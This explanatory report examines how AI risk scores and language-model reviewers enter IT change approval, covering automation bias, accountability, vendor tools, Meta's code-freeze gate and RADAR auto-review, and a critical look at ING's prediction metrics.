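# AI recommendations in IT and security change approval: automation bias and accountability

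## How IT changes are approved, and what automation bias means

In IT, a change is any addition, modification or removal that could affect a service, such as a new version of an application, a firewall rule or permission to access a database. Change approval is the decision to allow a change into production, the live systems that staff and customers use. Organisations control this decision because changes can break services. British financial firms reported nearly 1,000 serious incidents to their regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), in 2019 and attributed 17% of them to changes. The figure comes from the FCA's *Implementing technology change*, a review of more than a million changes at a sample of firms.

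Traditionally, a person or committee decided whether to approve a change based on a written request. *The New Change Management*, an article from the research firm Forrester, names several software suppliers that now use machine learning to assess risk, so an approver may open a request that already has a risk score. How much protection the approver then adds depends partly on the score and partly on the approval process, which had problems of its own before machine learning was introduced.

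### One firewall change, from request to closure

The *Firewall and Proxy Change Request Process* (2023) sets out how the US General Services Administration (GSA), a federal agency, handles changes to its firewalls, the devices and programs that control which network traffic may pass. It is detailed enough to trace a single request. Suppose a team has built a web application and wants the agency's outer firewall to let the public reach it.

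The team first logs the request on a form, listing the addresses and ports involved, the business reason, and an end date if the opening is temporary. The form creates a ticket, which serves as the record of the change from start to finish. GSA wants at least five business days' notice, and the application's security officer or security manager must approve the request before it goes any further.

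In the next step, assessment, one team scans the machines behind the proposed opening for operating system weaknesses, and another scans the web application if needed. The security operations team sends anything that needs repair back to the security officer, then verifies the repair by hand or with a second scan. No weakness rated high or critical should remain when security operations gives its approval. If the security manager also agrees, the request moves to the firewall team's queue with a decision to process or deny it.

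The firewall team makes the change only after these steps, at a suitable time, and marks the ticket resolved. Security operations finishes by adding the request details, the approval and the implemented change to the ticket. *What is IT change management*, a guide from Atlassian, which sells software for this work, adds a review at closure to check whether the change succeeded and met its schedule and budget. A model that predicts which changes will fail has to be trained on records like these.

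This process already uses a machine's output. The scanner's ratings of "high" and "critical" act as a gate, which the change cannot pass until a condition is met. GSA typically omits the scans for internal firewalls, so the amount of checking varies with exposure.

### Change types, the change authority and the board

ITIL, a widely used body of guidance on running IT services, sorts changes into three types, illustrated here with Atlassian's examples. A standard change is low-risk, frequent and pre-approved, such as replacing a failing router with an identical one. The procedure has already been assessed, so it doesn't need a new assessment each time. A normal change, such as moving to a new data centre, has no pre-approved procedure and is assessed and approved individually. A small website change is also a normal change, but it can go through much faster. An emergency change restores a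 service or closes a security hole when a long review would do more harm than a hurried fix.

Emergency changes still get some checking. At GSA, an urgent request can be made by talking to the director of security operations, but a system owner or manager must have approved it beforehand, the paperwork must follow, and the scans still apply. In the US state of Idaho, the review comes afterwards. The Idaho Technology Authority's *Firewall* (2025) allows an emergency firewall opening to stay in place for ten working days or until a board can review it. The FCA found that about 1.5% of emergency changes caused a new incident, slightly below the rate for changes in general. It suggested that firms may take more care with emergency changes, but also that some failures may have been counted as part of the incident already open.

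A change authority is whoever has the right to authorise a change, which can be a manager, a colleague on the same team, or, for low-risk changes, an automated check. A change advisory board (CAB) is a group that meets to assess proposed changes, usually the riskier ones. In *Change Enablement*, guidance from Metro State, an American university, the change authority authorises changes and the CAB may give expert advice. In practice, the term is used more loosely. Atlassian describes the traditional CAB as approving or refusing each change, and in Idaho CAB stands for Configuration Authorization Board, which has the final say on firewall requests with a significant operational impact. "The CAB approved it" can therefore mean that the board made the decision or only that it did not object, a difference that matters after a failure.

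Segregation of duties, also called the four-eyes principle, applies throughout this process. It means that whoever makes a change may not be the only one to approve it. Regulatory frameworks often require this separation, which guards against fraud and error by preventing any one person from controlling a change from end to end. Either a board or a colleague who reviews the code before it joins the main version can satisfy the rule. However, the rule does not by itself ensure that the second person reviews the change carefully, because clicking "approve" after four seconds meets the formal requirement just as reading for an hour does.

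### Why organisations moved to reviewing by risk

The most obvious reason change boards don't review every change is volume. Firms in the FCA's review put an average of 35,000 changes each into production in 2019, nearly a hundred a day. A board that met every two weeks and reviewed every change would have about 1,350 to consider at each meeting.

The other reason is delay. The DORA research programme (DevOps Research and Assessment), which studies how well organisations deliver software, argues that extra approvals slow releases, so teams save up changes and ship them in large batches, which have more in them to go wrong. On this view, a heavy approval process can add to the risk it is meant to reduce. The programme's *State of DevOps 2019* (2019) reports supporting survey data. Consistent with this, the FCA found from firms' own records that those releasing smaller changes more often had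 higher success rates.

In its main result on boards, the programme found that respondents whose organisations required an external body, such as a CAB or a senior manager, to approve significant changes were 2.6 times more likely to be in the lowest-performing group. It also looked for a link between formal approval and fewer failed changes but found no evidence of one. Forrester's own research similarly found that sending every change to a CAB, whatever the risk, did not correlate with better availability (the share of time a service is up), better business results or a better change failure rate.

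Both findings are correlations from surveys, and the figure of 2.6 partly reflects how performance was measured. DORA researchers sorted respondents into performance groups by how often they deploy, how long a change takes to reach production, how fast they restore service, and how many changes fail. Waiting for an outside body's approval almost by definition lengthens the time a change takes to reach production. The lack of a link with failure rates is more relevant to safety, but failing to find a link in a survey doesn't show that none exists. The evidence comes from people rating statements, such as one in DORA's *Survey Questions* that production changes need an external body's approval. DORA recruited respondents through mailing lists, social media and word of mouth, and it says the sample is probably limited to people who already know DevOps, in which development and operations teams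 merge or work closely together.

Causation could also run the other way. The FCA found more failed changes at firms with more old technology, and a firm with fragile old systems has good reason to keep a CAB. Such a firm would appear in a survey with both a CAB and poor performance, even if the CAB helped somewhat.

Neither result is a reason to drop approval. Forrester also found that effective change management correlated strongly with availability, but "effective" is a judgement about results, so the correlation gives little help in choosing a procedure. Forrester objects to claims that the DORA research programme disproved change management, because the research compares centralised with decentralised approval and never tests having no approval. The FCA's records also support keeping approval, since firms whose governance arrangements had been in place for more than a year had proportionately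 fewer incidents caused by changes than firms with newer arrangements.

The DORA research programme recommends peer review during development, with automated tests, and a CAB that coordinates teams but does not review individual changes. Its guidance on change approval lists "treating all changes equally" as a common pitfall, because reviewers then have no attention left for the changes that need it, and advises teams to flag high-risk changes early for extra scrutiny. Idaho's procedure does this on a small scale, with a coordinator who reviews each firewall request, puts low-risk ones into the next weekly round, and sends those with significant impact to the board.

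The process then depends on how well changes are sorted by risk. The FCA's figures suggest that firms' own labels helped predict incidents, since 3.8% of the changes they classed as major caused one, against 1.6% of all changes. But major changes were few and produced about 2,600 of more than 13,700 incidents, so over four fifths of incidents came from other changes. An organisation that concentrates its reviewers on the highest-risk changes has them check the changes that are individually most likely to fail, but most of the changes that fail will get only lighter checks.

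### Automation bias and approval fatigue

Automation bias also becomes possible when software sorts changes or advises the person who decides on them. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the tendency to rely too much on automated outputs while discounting information that contradicts them. The report attributes this to people overlooking the signs of an error or rating the machine's judgement above their own. The size of the bias seems to vary with the task, the interface and how far people have to account for their decisions.

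Automation bias leads to two kinds of mistake, which psychologists call errors of commission and errors of omission. In a commission error, a person acts on wrong advice. For example, a tool labels a firewall request "low risk", and the approver accepts the label even though the request shows that the new rule would open the payroll database to the internet. The wrong advice can also be too cautious. If the tool scores an urgent security patch as dangerous, the approver may refuse it despite clean test results in the ticket, leaving the vulnerability unpatched.

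In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the machine did not flag it. Suppose the scan of the new web application comes back clean. The approver takes this as an all-clear and does not notice that the rule would open two hundred addresses when the business case mentions one. The scanner worked correctly, because it tests machines for known weaknesses and does not check how broad a rule is. Omission errors are harder to trace afterwards because the ticket contains no wrong advice.

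Automation bias occurs when an approver follows a machine's advice and checks less than the case calls for. It is clearest when the contrary evidence was already in view. A bad approval that follows a bad score is not enough to show the bias, because the approver might have missed the problem without any tool. Showing it requires comparing decisions on the same or similar changes with and without the machine's advice. If a score is nearly always right and slow to check, usually accepting it may be a sensible use of the approver's time.

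Approval fatigue is the decline in checking as a person is asked to approve many routine requests. It can look like automation bias, but it doesn't require a machine recommendation. A manager with forty access requests on a Friday afternoon, all from colleagues she knows and for the same system, may stop opening them after about twenty. If the thirty-first asks for administrator rights, she approves it without noticing. Hiding a risk score from her would not help, because there was none. Sending her fewer requests probably would, but if a model chooses which ones she sees, she will miss any risky request it leaves out.

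The FCA found that CABs approved over 90% of the major changes they reviewed, and that in some firms the CAB did not reject a single one all year. It questioned whether CABs work as a check at all, and suggested that many act more like "flight control", which would mean preventing changes from interfering with each other. That may be right, but a high approval rate cannot establish it, or show that board members are fatigued, because most major changes go well and even a board with perfect foresight would approve most of them. The prospect of review may also lead teams to prepare better or withdraw weak requests, and nobody can observe how a rejected change would have turned out.

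### Three questions inside "who is responsible?"

Suppose the firewall rule is applied and exposes personal data. Asking who is responsible combines three questions. *Accountability (Principle 1.5)*, part of the AI principles of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), helps to separate them. Responsibility, in one of its uses, is a causal link between an actor and an outcome, here between the engineer who typed the rule and the exposure. Accountability is the duty to answer for the outcome, which includes explaining why the decision seemed right, acting to prevent a repeat, and bearing the consequences. That duty may fall on the approver or on the manager who designed the process. Liability is the legal question of who faces the fine or the claim for damages. That may well be the organisation, whatever it decides internally about the engineer and the approver. The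 OECD warns that the three words overlap and shift in meaning between languages and cultures, so a policy that only names a "responsible person" may not make clear which of the three is meant.

Software can assess a change and, in some set-ups, approve it. The OECD principle places accountability on the organisations and individuals that develop, deploy or operate an AI system, according to their roles and ability to act, and not on the system. After a wrong recommendation, the supplier that built the model, the firm that put it into the approval process, or the person who approved the change could be accountable. Under the principle, these organisations and individuals should also ensure traceability by keeping records of data and decisions that let someone reconstruct what happened. A change ticket shows who approved the change and when, but usually not what the approver looked at before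 approving it.

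## How an AI recommendation enters the approval decision

Software can take part in approving a change in four ways. It can advise the approver, choose how much review the change gets, block the change unless someone obtains an exception, or approve the change without a person. Each way leaves more to the software than the one before. An approver who only receives advice still opens every request, whereas under automatic approval people write the rules beforehand and mostly look at the changes that fail.

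These arrangements are hard to separate in practice, because one product can offer several of them and because much depends on what happens when nobody responds. Even when a tool only gives advice, a change can go through if the organisation has set unanswered requests to be approved automatically on their due date.

### Advice to the approver

Suppose the firewall request for the new web application arrives in ServiceNow, a product in which organisations log, assess and approve changes. The ticket has a risk rating of high, medium or low. ServiceNow's *Explain the risk of a change request by using Now Assist* describes a button that prompts a language model to write an explanation of that rating. The model uses the description, the implementation plan, the assigned team, the rule that produced the rating, and similar past changes with the incidents they caused. The explanation opens in a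 window on the ticket with a list of relevant past changes, and the user can ask for a longer or shorter version.

The explanation button appears only once the ticket has a rating. The language model receives that rating as an input and writes reasons for it, without assessing the risk afresh. Someone who treats the explanation as a second opinion therefore counts the same rating twice. If the rating is wrong, the explanation will probably still argue for it fluently, although the list of past changes at least gives the reader something to check.

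Other tools give different kinds of advice. ServiceNow's *Change success score* describes a score for a team based on how its earlier changes went, which staff can open from an icon beside the team's name. Because the score rates the team and not the proposed change, a team with a good record keeps its good score even when it proposes something unusually dangerous. IBM's *Change risk in ChatOps* describes a risk assessment that appears in a chat channel with a confidence percentage and thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. The percentage depends on the organisation having past tickets for that type of change.

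BigPanda, which sells software for preventing and handling IT incidents, gives each planned change a score from 0 to 100 and a rating from "Very Low" to "Critical". According to BigPanda's *Change Risk Score Calculation*, the score blends five categories of risk so that no single signal can dominate. Blending can also hide a warning. If the five categories counted equally, a change that scored 90 in one and 10 in each of the others would get a total of 26. An approver who looked only at the total would have little reason to open the category that scored 90.

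AI can also write part of the request that the approver reads. ServiceNow's *Change risk and impact analysis AI agent* describes an agent, a program that uses a language model to carry out a series of steps. The agent looks for similar past changes, drafts an analysis of risk and impact, and revises it with the user. If it finds no similar changes, it asks the user whether to base the analysis on best practices instead. An analysis based on best practices may look much like one based on twenty past changes, so the approver needs to know which one they are reading.

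The approver and the employer decide how much work the approver still does. BMC, another supplier, encourages approvers to do less. *Assessing the risk for a change request* tells change managers that they can use BMC's AI-suggested information to approve, hold or reject a change "without manually evaluating the risks". The same page warns them not to approve any change that has no plan for failure, so BMC does expect them to read at least part of the request. But if a manager takes the quoted advice literally, the only risk assessment is the AI's.

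An unanswered request normally waits. Under ServiceNow's *Approval status*, one rejection rejects the change, approval needs a yes from every approver, and until then the status is usually "Requested". An administrator can change this by setting a due date. ServiceNow's *Use the Apply Change Approval Policy flow action* lists four settings: no due date, or automatic approval, rejection or cancellation when the date arrives. Automatic approval would approve forty requests that a manager never opened. The form has no field that ties this outcome to the risk rating. An organisation that wants unanswered requests to be blocked when the change is risky and approved when it is safe has to build that distinction into its process.

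The ticket keeps some of the AI's advice. ServiceNow's *IT Service Management AI agent collection assess quality of a change request* describes a check on how well someone has filled in a request, and the software saves the report in the ticket's work notes and in a separate table. The documentation mentions a button for copying the written risk explanation but no step that saves it to the ticket, so an investigator might never find the explanation that the approver relied on. Approvers may not have opened the full ticket either, since ServiceNow's *Combined Now Assist AI agents release notes* announce an agent that lets them view and approve pending requests from a chat window.

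### Routing to a lighter or heavier review

A risk rating has more influence when it determines who reviews the change. ServiceNow's *Change approval policies* explains how an organisation sets this up. A policy has inputs, such as the risk rating and the request's current stage. It also has conditions, which ServiceNow calls decisions, and approval definitions, which state whose approval the change needs. Every condition that matches takes effect, so one policy can handle all the approvals for a type of change.

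Occhialin, a ServiceNow employee, described the policy for normal changes that came with an older version of the product. Members of the team assigned to the change approve it first. If the risk is moderate or high, the request goes to the change advisory board (CAB). If the risk is low, the team's manager can give final approval without sending the request to the board. Under this policy, a one-level difference in the firewall request's risk rating would determine whether anyone outside the team considered it.

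Occhialin explains that a group approval can wait for every member to respond or take the first response as the group's answer. With the first-response setting, whichever member responds first may decide for a board of eight.

The policy works the same way whether AI or something else produced the rating. Stanford University uses a questionnaire, described in its *Change Impacts and Risks*, with five questions and weighted answers. These produce a risk level so that the CAB can concentrate on the two highest levels. ServiceNow also has a machine-learning add-on for change risk, which a user names in the forum thread *Risk Intelligence for Change Management* (2024). ServiceNow has published instructions for using the team's success score as a condition in an approval policy, so a team's past record can determine how closely anyone examines its next change.

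A calculated rating can also replace a person's judgement before any approver sees the request. Freshservice, a competing product, checks each submitted change against the organisation's risk policies. According to *Risk assessment using surveys in a change request*, the calculated risk level overrides the one already on the ticket if the two differ. As described, the override can raise or lower the rating, so an engineer who marked a change "high" because she knew the system was fragile could find it changed to "low" and put on a lighter approval route.

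Routing shortens the board's agenda, but the board doesn't see the requests sent elsewhere. Its members therefore can't object to those requests, whereas an approver who receives a low score as advice can still disagree with it. If the chosen reviewer doesn't respond, the request waits or follows the due-date setting, as it would on any other route.

Occhialin describes a ServiceNow log that records which policy applied to each change, which condition matched, and when. The log can show that the firewall request did not go to the board because it matched the low-risk condition. To find out why the request was rated low-risk, an investigator would also need the inputs to the rating as they stood at the time and, for a machine-learning score, the model version.

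### Blocking above a threshold: Meta's code-freeze gate

Meta uses a risk score to stop some code changes from joining its main codebase during sensitive periods. Many companies have a code freeze, a period when they stop or limit such changes. According to *Moving Faster and Reducing Risk* (Abreu, Murali and colleagues, 2024), Meta has a freeze over Black Friday because heavy use makes an outage more harmful and fewer engineers are at work to repair one.

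Meta began with blunter methods. It first blocked every change during a freeze unless the engineer got an exception, and engineers objected that this stopped changes to internal tools that could not cause an outage for users. Managers then had an expert in each area list the folders that seemed most dangerous, and the software blocked or held any change to those folders. This was still crude because it held even changes to comments, which are notes for human readers that have no effect on the program.

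*Leveraging Risk Models to Improve Productivity for Effective Code Un-Freeze at Scale* (Mockus, Abreu and colleagues, 2025) describes the statistical models that replaced the lists. The earlier model scored files, and a later one scored the whole change. Both use logistic regression, which gives each feature of a change a weight and turns the weighted total into a probability. The features include how many files the change touches, whether any of those files had been part of a change that caused an outage, and how much the author has worked on them. Meta has since built the score on Llama, its own language model, which can also process the code itself.

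The period determines how much the gate blocks:

- On weekends, it holds back the riskiest 5% of changes.
- When an outage would have a medium impact on users, it holds back the riskiest 10%.
- When an outage would have a high impact, as around Black Friday, it holds back the riskiest 50%.

Outside these periods the gate is off. Out of 1,000 proposed changes, the three levels would stop about 50, 100 and 500, respectively. At every level, some changes that would cause outages score low enough to get through.

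Quality engineers, software engineers and managers choose the level by comparing the share of changes that a threshold would stop with the share of past outages it would have caught. They then run the model on three to six months of past changes and set the threshold for the freeze at the score that the desired share of those changes exceeded. The levels are not rigid, and the gate stopped 26% of changes during a three-day period in July 2023.

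A developer whose change is over the threshold sees the risk score on the code review page, with reasons for it and possible ways to reduce it, and can give feedback. The reasons are not a complete account of the risk, because they are chosen partly for the advice they imply. In Meta's past data, changes with more reviewers and better-tested files were more likely to cause outages, probably because engineers were already taking extra care with dangerous code. Showing developers this pattern would in effect advise them to test and review less. Because many features overlap, Mockus and colleagues could choose a set that predicts about as well and points to sensible action.

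If the developer does nothing, the change stays out until the freeze ends, so a change that the gate stops on Friday can land on Monday. This default is safer than approval on a due date, but the gate blocks changes based on risk, whether they are new features or repairs. A developer with an urgent fix in a fragile part of the code therefore has to seek an exception.

The two accounts of the gate differ somewhat on how exceptions work. Abreu and colleagues describe a set of standard reasons that send the change to managers, who may accept the reason and let the change land. Mockus and colleagues describe reasons with prior approval, which allow a developer to land the change without asking a manager at the time. In the July period, 8.8% of all changes landed for such reasons. Developers escalated another 1.0%, and 0.28% landed after a manager agreed. For each exception a manager approved,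 about thirty went through on a reason the developer had selected. For most of these changes, the gate made the developer stop and give a reason, which may be useful but is a weaker check than a decision by someone else.

Meta can produce these figures because its system records which changes the gate stopped and which ones landed with a stated reason. Its outage reviews also identify the change, if any, that triggered each outage. Together, these records would let an investigator trace an outage to a particular exception.

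Changes that score below the threshold still go through Meta's usual peer review and tests, so the gate adds a check to the normal process. During a freeze, however, it releases changes that a full freeze would have delayed, and nobody has to justify them.

The gate's design also does not apply directly to firewall rules, which are settings rather than program code. Meta says that configuration changes are another large source of its incidents, and that its models for predicting their risk are at an earlier stage. Work on predicting the risk of code changes is spreading to other companies. *Deployment Risk Assessment Using Diff-Aware Features* (Kurup, Suh and colleagues, 2026) presents a case study from Amazon's Prime Video, where live sports broadcasts create similar periods of high risk.

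### Approval without a person

The simplest form of automatic approval needs no AI. Atlassian's *Auto-approve standard changes* describes a rule in Jira, its work-tracking software, that looks for requests with the type "Standard" and moves them past the approval stage. Standard changes are pre-approved, so the rule only carries out an earlier decision. But because the rule relies on the label, if a person or a model wrongly labels the firewall request as standard, the request skips the approver who might have caught the mistake.

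ServiceNow allows automatic approval on any condition an organisation can write into a policy. For example, Occhialin suggests automatically approving changes from a development team that has met an agreed standard for test coverage (how much of the code its tests run) and linking the approval to the product owner. The software can do this because an approval definition can approve or reject "on behalf of a user", according to ServiceNow's *Create approval definitions*.

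The ticket can show an approval under the name of a product owner who never saw the change, which makes accountability unclear. A reader would have to know to check the log of applied policies to find out that a rule had produced the approval. The product owner may reasonably answer for having agreed to the rule, but that is different from answering for a decision about one change, and the name on the ticket does not show which of the two applies.

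### Meta's RADAR, step by step

Meta has gone much further with code changes. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes RADAR (Risk Aware Diff Auto Review), a system that can review and land a change with no human reviewer. Meta built it because AI tools were producing code faster than people could review it. Changes per developer rose by 51% in a year, and Adams and colleagues attribute more than 80% of the increase to AI agents. Over the same period, the share of changes reviewed within 24 hours fell.

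**Authorship.** RADAR first determines whether a person or an automated source wrote the change. It divides automated sources into three classes. The first is fixed scripts that make the same mechanical edit in many places, such as replacing an outdated command. The second uses a language model to write the edits, so the result varies from file to file. The third is RACER, Meta's AI tool for routine coding jobs, which follows written instructions, called a runbook, for each kind of job.

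Fixed scripts get the least review, because their changes skip both the risk score and the language-model review once someone has vetted and approved the script. ITIL applies the same reasoning to standard changes, and it has the same weakness, since an unnoticed flaw in the script can reach every file the script edits.

To qualify, a RACER runbook must have caused no production incidents in the previous 60 days. Over the same period, people must have reversed or rejected few of its changes, and it must have landed enough changes to judge it by. Each runbook has a daily limit on the changes it can land, from 10 up to 2,000 for those with a good record. Meta also keeps a list of banned runbooks, including some that have caused incidents.

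The rejection rate may become less informative as automation spreads. When people review a runbook's changes, a low rate suggests that the changes are good, but once most changes land without review, it may only reflect how few were checked. Incidents and reversals are less affected because somebody usually notices when a service breaks.

When a person writes a change, RADAR checks whether the author qualifies for automatic review. The author must work in an eligible role, such as software engineer or data scientist, or have committed more than ten changes in the past year. Software engineering interns must have been employed for at least 60 days. The author must also have an associated on-call rotation, the schedule for who responds when a service fails, so there is a known group whose job includes dealing with a change that goes wrong. Adams and colleagues explain that the criteria limit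 automatic review to engineers with "established context and accountability".

**Static rules.** RADAR then applies fixed rules that involve no judgement about the code. It excludes open-source code, code that requires additional reviews, and code covered by the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the US law on controls over companies' financial reporting. For changes by people, it also excludes unfinished or previously rejected work, anything under a code freeze, and changes that contain certain phrases or touch certain file types. Automated tests must have acceptable results.

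The exclusion for financial-reporting code fits with segregation of duties, because when RADAR approves a person's change, no second person has approved it. Adams and colleagues don't discuss the law in detail. They say only that the exclusions protect areas where constraints require human judgement.

**Risk score.** RADAR uses the same risk score as the code-freeze gate but applies a much stricter threshold. The weekend freeze blocks only the riskiest 5% of changes. For changes by human authors, RADAR's default threshold is P5, which means that only the safest 5% can continue towards automatic approval and the rest go to a human reviewer.

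| Source of the change | Risk score needed | Language-model review |
|---|---|---|
| Person | Safest 5% (P5) by default | Yes |
| RACER runbook on the approved list | Safest 50% (P50) | Yes |
| Other RACER runbooks and AI sources | Safest 20% (P20) | Yes |
| Vetted fixed script | None | No |

Automated sources thus get a more generous threshold than people do. This makes some sense, because a runbook does one narrow job and may have a long record at it, while a person's next change could be almost anything. But people face the stricter test even though they understand their changes and are available to explain them.

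Each organisation within Meta can also choose its own thresholds. Adams and colleagues report that one organisation's threshold for automated changes is so relaxed that it effectively bypasses the risk score and relies directly on the language-model reviewer. Elsewhere, the paper reports P50 and P20 thresholds for the same organisation, so it is unclear when the bypass applies. A company can describe several layers of protection while one of its departments uses fewer.

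In language-model review, the model reads the change and sorts each part into safe and risky categories. Removing unused code, correcting documentation and adding tests count as safe. Logic errors, security weaknesses and large structural changes count as risks. To approve the change, the model must place every part in a safe category and report a confidence of at least 8 out of 10. Any sign of risk sends the change to a person.

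This layer can catch things that the other checks cannot, because static rules check file names and sizes but not what the code does. The figure of 8 out of 10 is the model's rating of its own judgement, and it does not mean that 80% of such approvals are correct. Adams and colleagues report that changes reviewed by RADAR had fewer incidents and reversals than other changes, but they do not break these results down by the model's confidence.

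**Landing.** The last step again depends on who wrote the change. A human author whose change passes all the checks can land it at once and have a colleague review it afterwards. If the change also meets stricter criteria, RADAR waives the later review. The author can still wait for a human reviewer instead, so for these changes one person always actively chooses to go ahead.

A change from an automated source that passes the AI checks lands automatically after a delay unless a human reviewer rejects it. ServiceNow's automatic approval on the due date also treats a lack of response as approval. The protection the delay gives depends on its length and on whether anyone is looking. Meta can configure the length, and the paper gives no figure for it. An hour's delay gives a reviewer a fair chance to object in the middle of a working day but very little chance at three in the morning. With up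 to 2,000 changes a day from a single runbook, nobody could read more than a small share of them.

Meta's review system records what authors and reviewers do and when. RADAR's operators track incidents and reversals so that they can pause a source that causes trouble. For a RACER change that nobody opened, this record would show the runbook, the checks the change passed and that nobody objected. The people who could answer for the change would be those who approved the runbook and set its thresholds, perhaps months before the change existed.

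## How well models predict which changes will fail

Researchers usually test a risk score on past changes. They train a model on one set of closed tickets, have it score another set, and compare the scores with the incidents that followed.

*Learning from Change* (Kapel, Lennartz and colleagues, 2026) reports a test at ING, a Dutch bank with more than 15,000 engineers, that covers hardware and networks as well as software. The test used 175,000 changes that the bank put into production between November 2022 and October 2023. A change counted as incident-causing if an incident ticket in the two most urgent of the bank's five priority levels named it as the cause. About 2.4% of the changes, roughly 4,000, met this definition.

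The researchers split the data by time. They trained the models on the first eight months (120,000 changes), used the next two months (26,000) to choose the cut-off above which a change counts as risky, and tested the models on the last two (30,000). A random split would let a model learn from changes made after the ones it is scoring, and an approver never has that information.

The test compared three models with the bank's existing risk score, which a set of rules calculates from the details on a ticket. The score runs from 0 to 100, and 60 or more counts as high risk. All three models use boosted trees, a method that builds many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. Kapel and colleagues chose this method partly because auditors need to know why a change got its score, and established techniques can show how much each input contributed to a boosted-tree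 prediction.

### Precision, recall and AUC

Precision is the share of flagged changes that cause an incident. If a score flags 100 changes and 4 of them cause incidents, its precision is 0.04. Recall is the share of harmful changes that the score flags, so a score that flags 10 out of 50 harmful changes has a recall of 0.2. Flagging more changes is an easy way to raise recall, but it usually lowers precision. A tool that flagged every change would have perfect recall but would not help reviewers tell harmful changes from safe ones.

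AUC, short for "area under the curve", measures how well a score ranks changes, regardless of the cut-off. It is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful change scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect ranking.

| Score tested at ING | AUC | Precision | "Weighted recall" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing rules | 0.55 | 0.04 | 0.56 |
| HGBC (boosted trees) | 0.61 | 0.02 | 0.86 |
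| XGBoost (boosted trees) | 0.71 | 0.05 | 0.89 |
| LightGBM (boosted trees) | 0.67 | 0.02 | 0.91 |
| LightGBM with team records | 0.60 | 0.04 | 0.93 |

A precision figure means little without the base rate, the share of all changes that are harmful. If 2.4% of the test changes caused incidents, flagging changes at random would give a precision of about 0.024. XGBoost's 0.05 would then be about twice as good as chance, and the 0.02 of HGBC and plain LightGBM no better. However, 2.4% is the rate for the whole year, and the paper doesn't give the rate for the two test months. Those months probably included an unusual period around early September, when Kapel and colleagues say there were few changes and strict supervision. If the rate was lower in the test months, 0.02 could be slightly better than chance.

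The AUC doesn't depend on the base rate, so it is the safer figure to compare. XGBoost clearly ranked changes better than the bank's rules by this measure, though it would still rank the harmless change as riskier in nearly three out of ten pairs of one harmless and one harmful change. The comparison also slightly disadvantages the rules, because their score combines the chance of failure with the damage a failure would do. A change to a vital system can therefore score high because an outage there would be expensive, even if one is unlikely.

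### ING's headline measure is accuracy under another name

Kapel and colleagues name LightGBM as the best model, mainly because it has the highest "weighted recall", at 0.91. Under the paper's formula, this score does not mean that LightGBM catches 91% of harmful changes, although they describe the rules' 0.56 on the same measure as finding 56% of the relevant cases.

It works out recall for the harmful changes and again for the harmless ones, then averages the two in proportion to the size of each group. Write H for the number of harmful changes, S for the number of harmless ones and N for the total:

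weighted recall = (H/N) × (harmful changes flagged / H) + (S/N) × (harmless changes passed / S)

H and S cancel, which leaves:

weighted recall = (harmful changes flagged + harmless changes passed) / N

This is the model's accuracy, the share of all changes that it classified correctly. The documentation for scikit-learn, a software library that Kapel and colleagues used, states the same equivalence on its *sklearn.metrics.recall_score* page. When harmful changes are rare, accuracy is a poor measure of whether a model finds them. At ING's yearly rate, a program that always answered "no incident" would be 97.6% accurate but would miss every harmful change.

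The paper also weights severe cases more heavily in the evaluation. A change that led to a major or priority 1 incident counts five times, one that led to a priority 2 incident counts three times, and a harmless change counts once. Out of 10,000 changes, 240 would be harmful and 9,760 harmless. If all 240 led to priority 2 incidents, they would count as 720, and the program that never flags anything would score 9,760 out of 10,480, or 93.1%. If all 240 led to major or priority 1 incidents, they would count as 1,200, and the program would score 89.1%. Its actual score lies between the two, depending on the mix of incidents. LightGBM's 0.91 and 0.93 fall inside this range, so even with the weights it may do no better than that program.

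The published figures allow a rough estimate of ordinary recall. If weighted recall is plain accuracy and 2.4% of the test changes were harmful, then:

recall = precision × (1 − 0.024 − accuracy) / (0.024 × (1 − 2 × precision))

By this estimate, LightGBM would have caught about 6% of the harmful changes and XGBoost about 20%. Because the paper rounds its figures to two decimals, the ranges are roughly 4–8% and 17–23%. LightGBM would have flagged about 7% of all changes to catch that 6%, which is no better than flagging changes at random. XGBoost would have flagged about 10% to catch its 20%. The estimates are sensitive to the base rate. If 1.5% of changes in the test months were harmful, they would be about 10% and 35%, still far below 91%.

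The measure also affects which model looks best. When Kapel and colleagues added records of each team's past performance to LightGBM, weighted recall, which is equivalent to accuracy, rose from 0.91 to 0.93, while the AUC fell from 0.67 to 0.60. They accept the fall because AUC can mislead when harmful changes are rare. The concern is fair, but accuracy misleads then too, and a model can raise its accuracy simply by flagging fewer changes. The two versions may also have been tested on different changes, because the analysis with team records left out tickets with no product named, about half of the total.

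Another problem with the figures for the old rules is that two of them conflict. The paper gives a weighted recall of 0.56 and a weighted F2 of 0.88. Weighted F2 combines precision and recall, giving recall more influence, and with a weighted recall of 0.56 it could not exceed about 0.61 even if precision were perfect. At least one of the two numbers must be wrong or come from a different formula. If the 0.56 is right, the rules raised false alarms on more than 40% of all changes, but with a precision of 0.04 they would also have caught well over half of the harmful ones, many more than LightGBM. The paper's claim that LightGBM catches more harmful changes than the rules therefore has little support. XGBoost's AUC is better evidence for machine learning at ING.

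### What the ING model bases its score on

Kapel and colleagues also found that the text of the ticket influenced LightGBM's predictions most, followed by the system being changed, the team assigned to the work and the team supporting the system. Most of the factors in the bank's rules, such as confidentiality ratings and the complexity of the deployment, were not among the fifteen most influential inputs.

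The quarter of the year was also influential. Kapel and colleagues suggest that the bank may hold back risky changes late in a period that has already had many outages. They may be right, but one year of data contains each quarter only once. Judging by the dates, the eight training months ran from November to June, so the model in the main test was trained on no changes from the third quarter.

Because the text of a change's description carries weight in the score, an engineer who learned which words lower the score could add them without changing anything else. Kapel and colleagues list the description among the things an engineer can improve after getting a high score. A fuller description may help reviewers, but it doesn't make the change less dangerous. The researchers also warn that their explanations show correlations, so engineers can't reliably use them to decide what to alter to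 get a better outcome.

### SENTRY and the case against risk questionnaires

People can also shape their answers to a questionnaire. This is the main complaint of Arulpragasam, Henrysson and colleagues (2026), in *SENTRY*, about how many banks assess risk. The person requesting a change answers a weighted questionnaire much like Stanford's. At the Royal Bank of Canada, where they built SENTRY, most changes came out as low risk, including ones that later caused incidents. Requesters who know how the scoring works can choose answers that keep the total down, and even honest requesters may not know which other systems depend on the one being changed. Approvers compensate by checking several separate tools themselves, in a review that averages ten minutes, but what they find rarely becomes part of the score.

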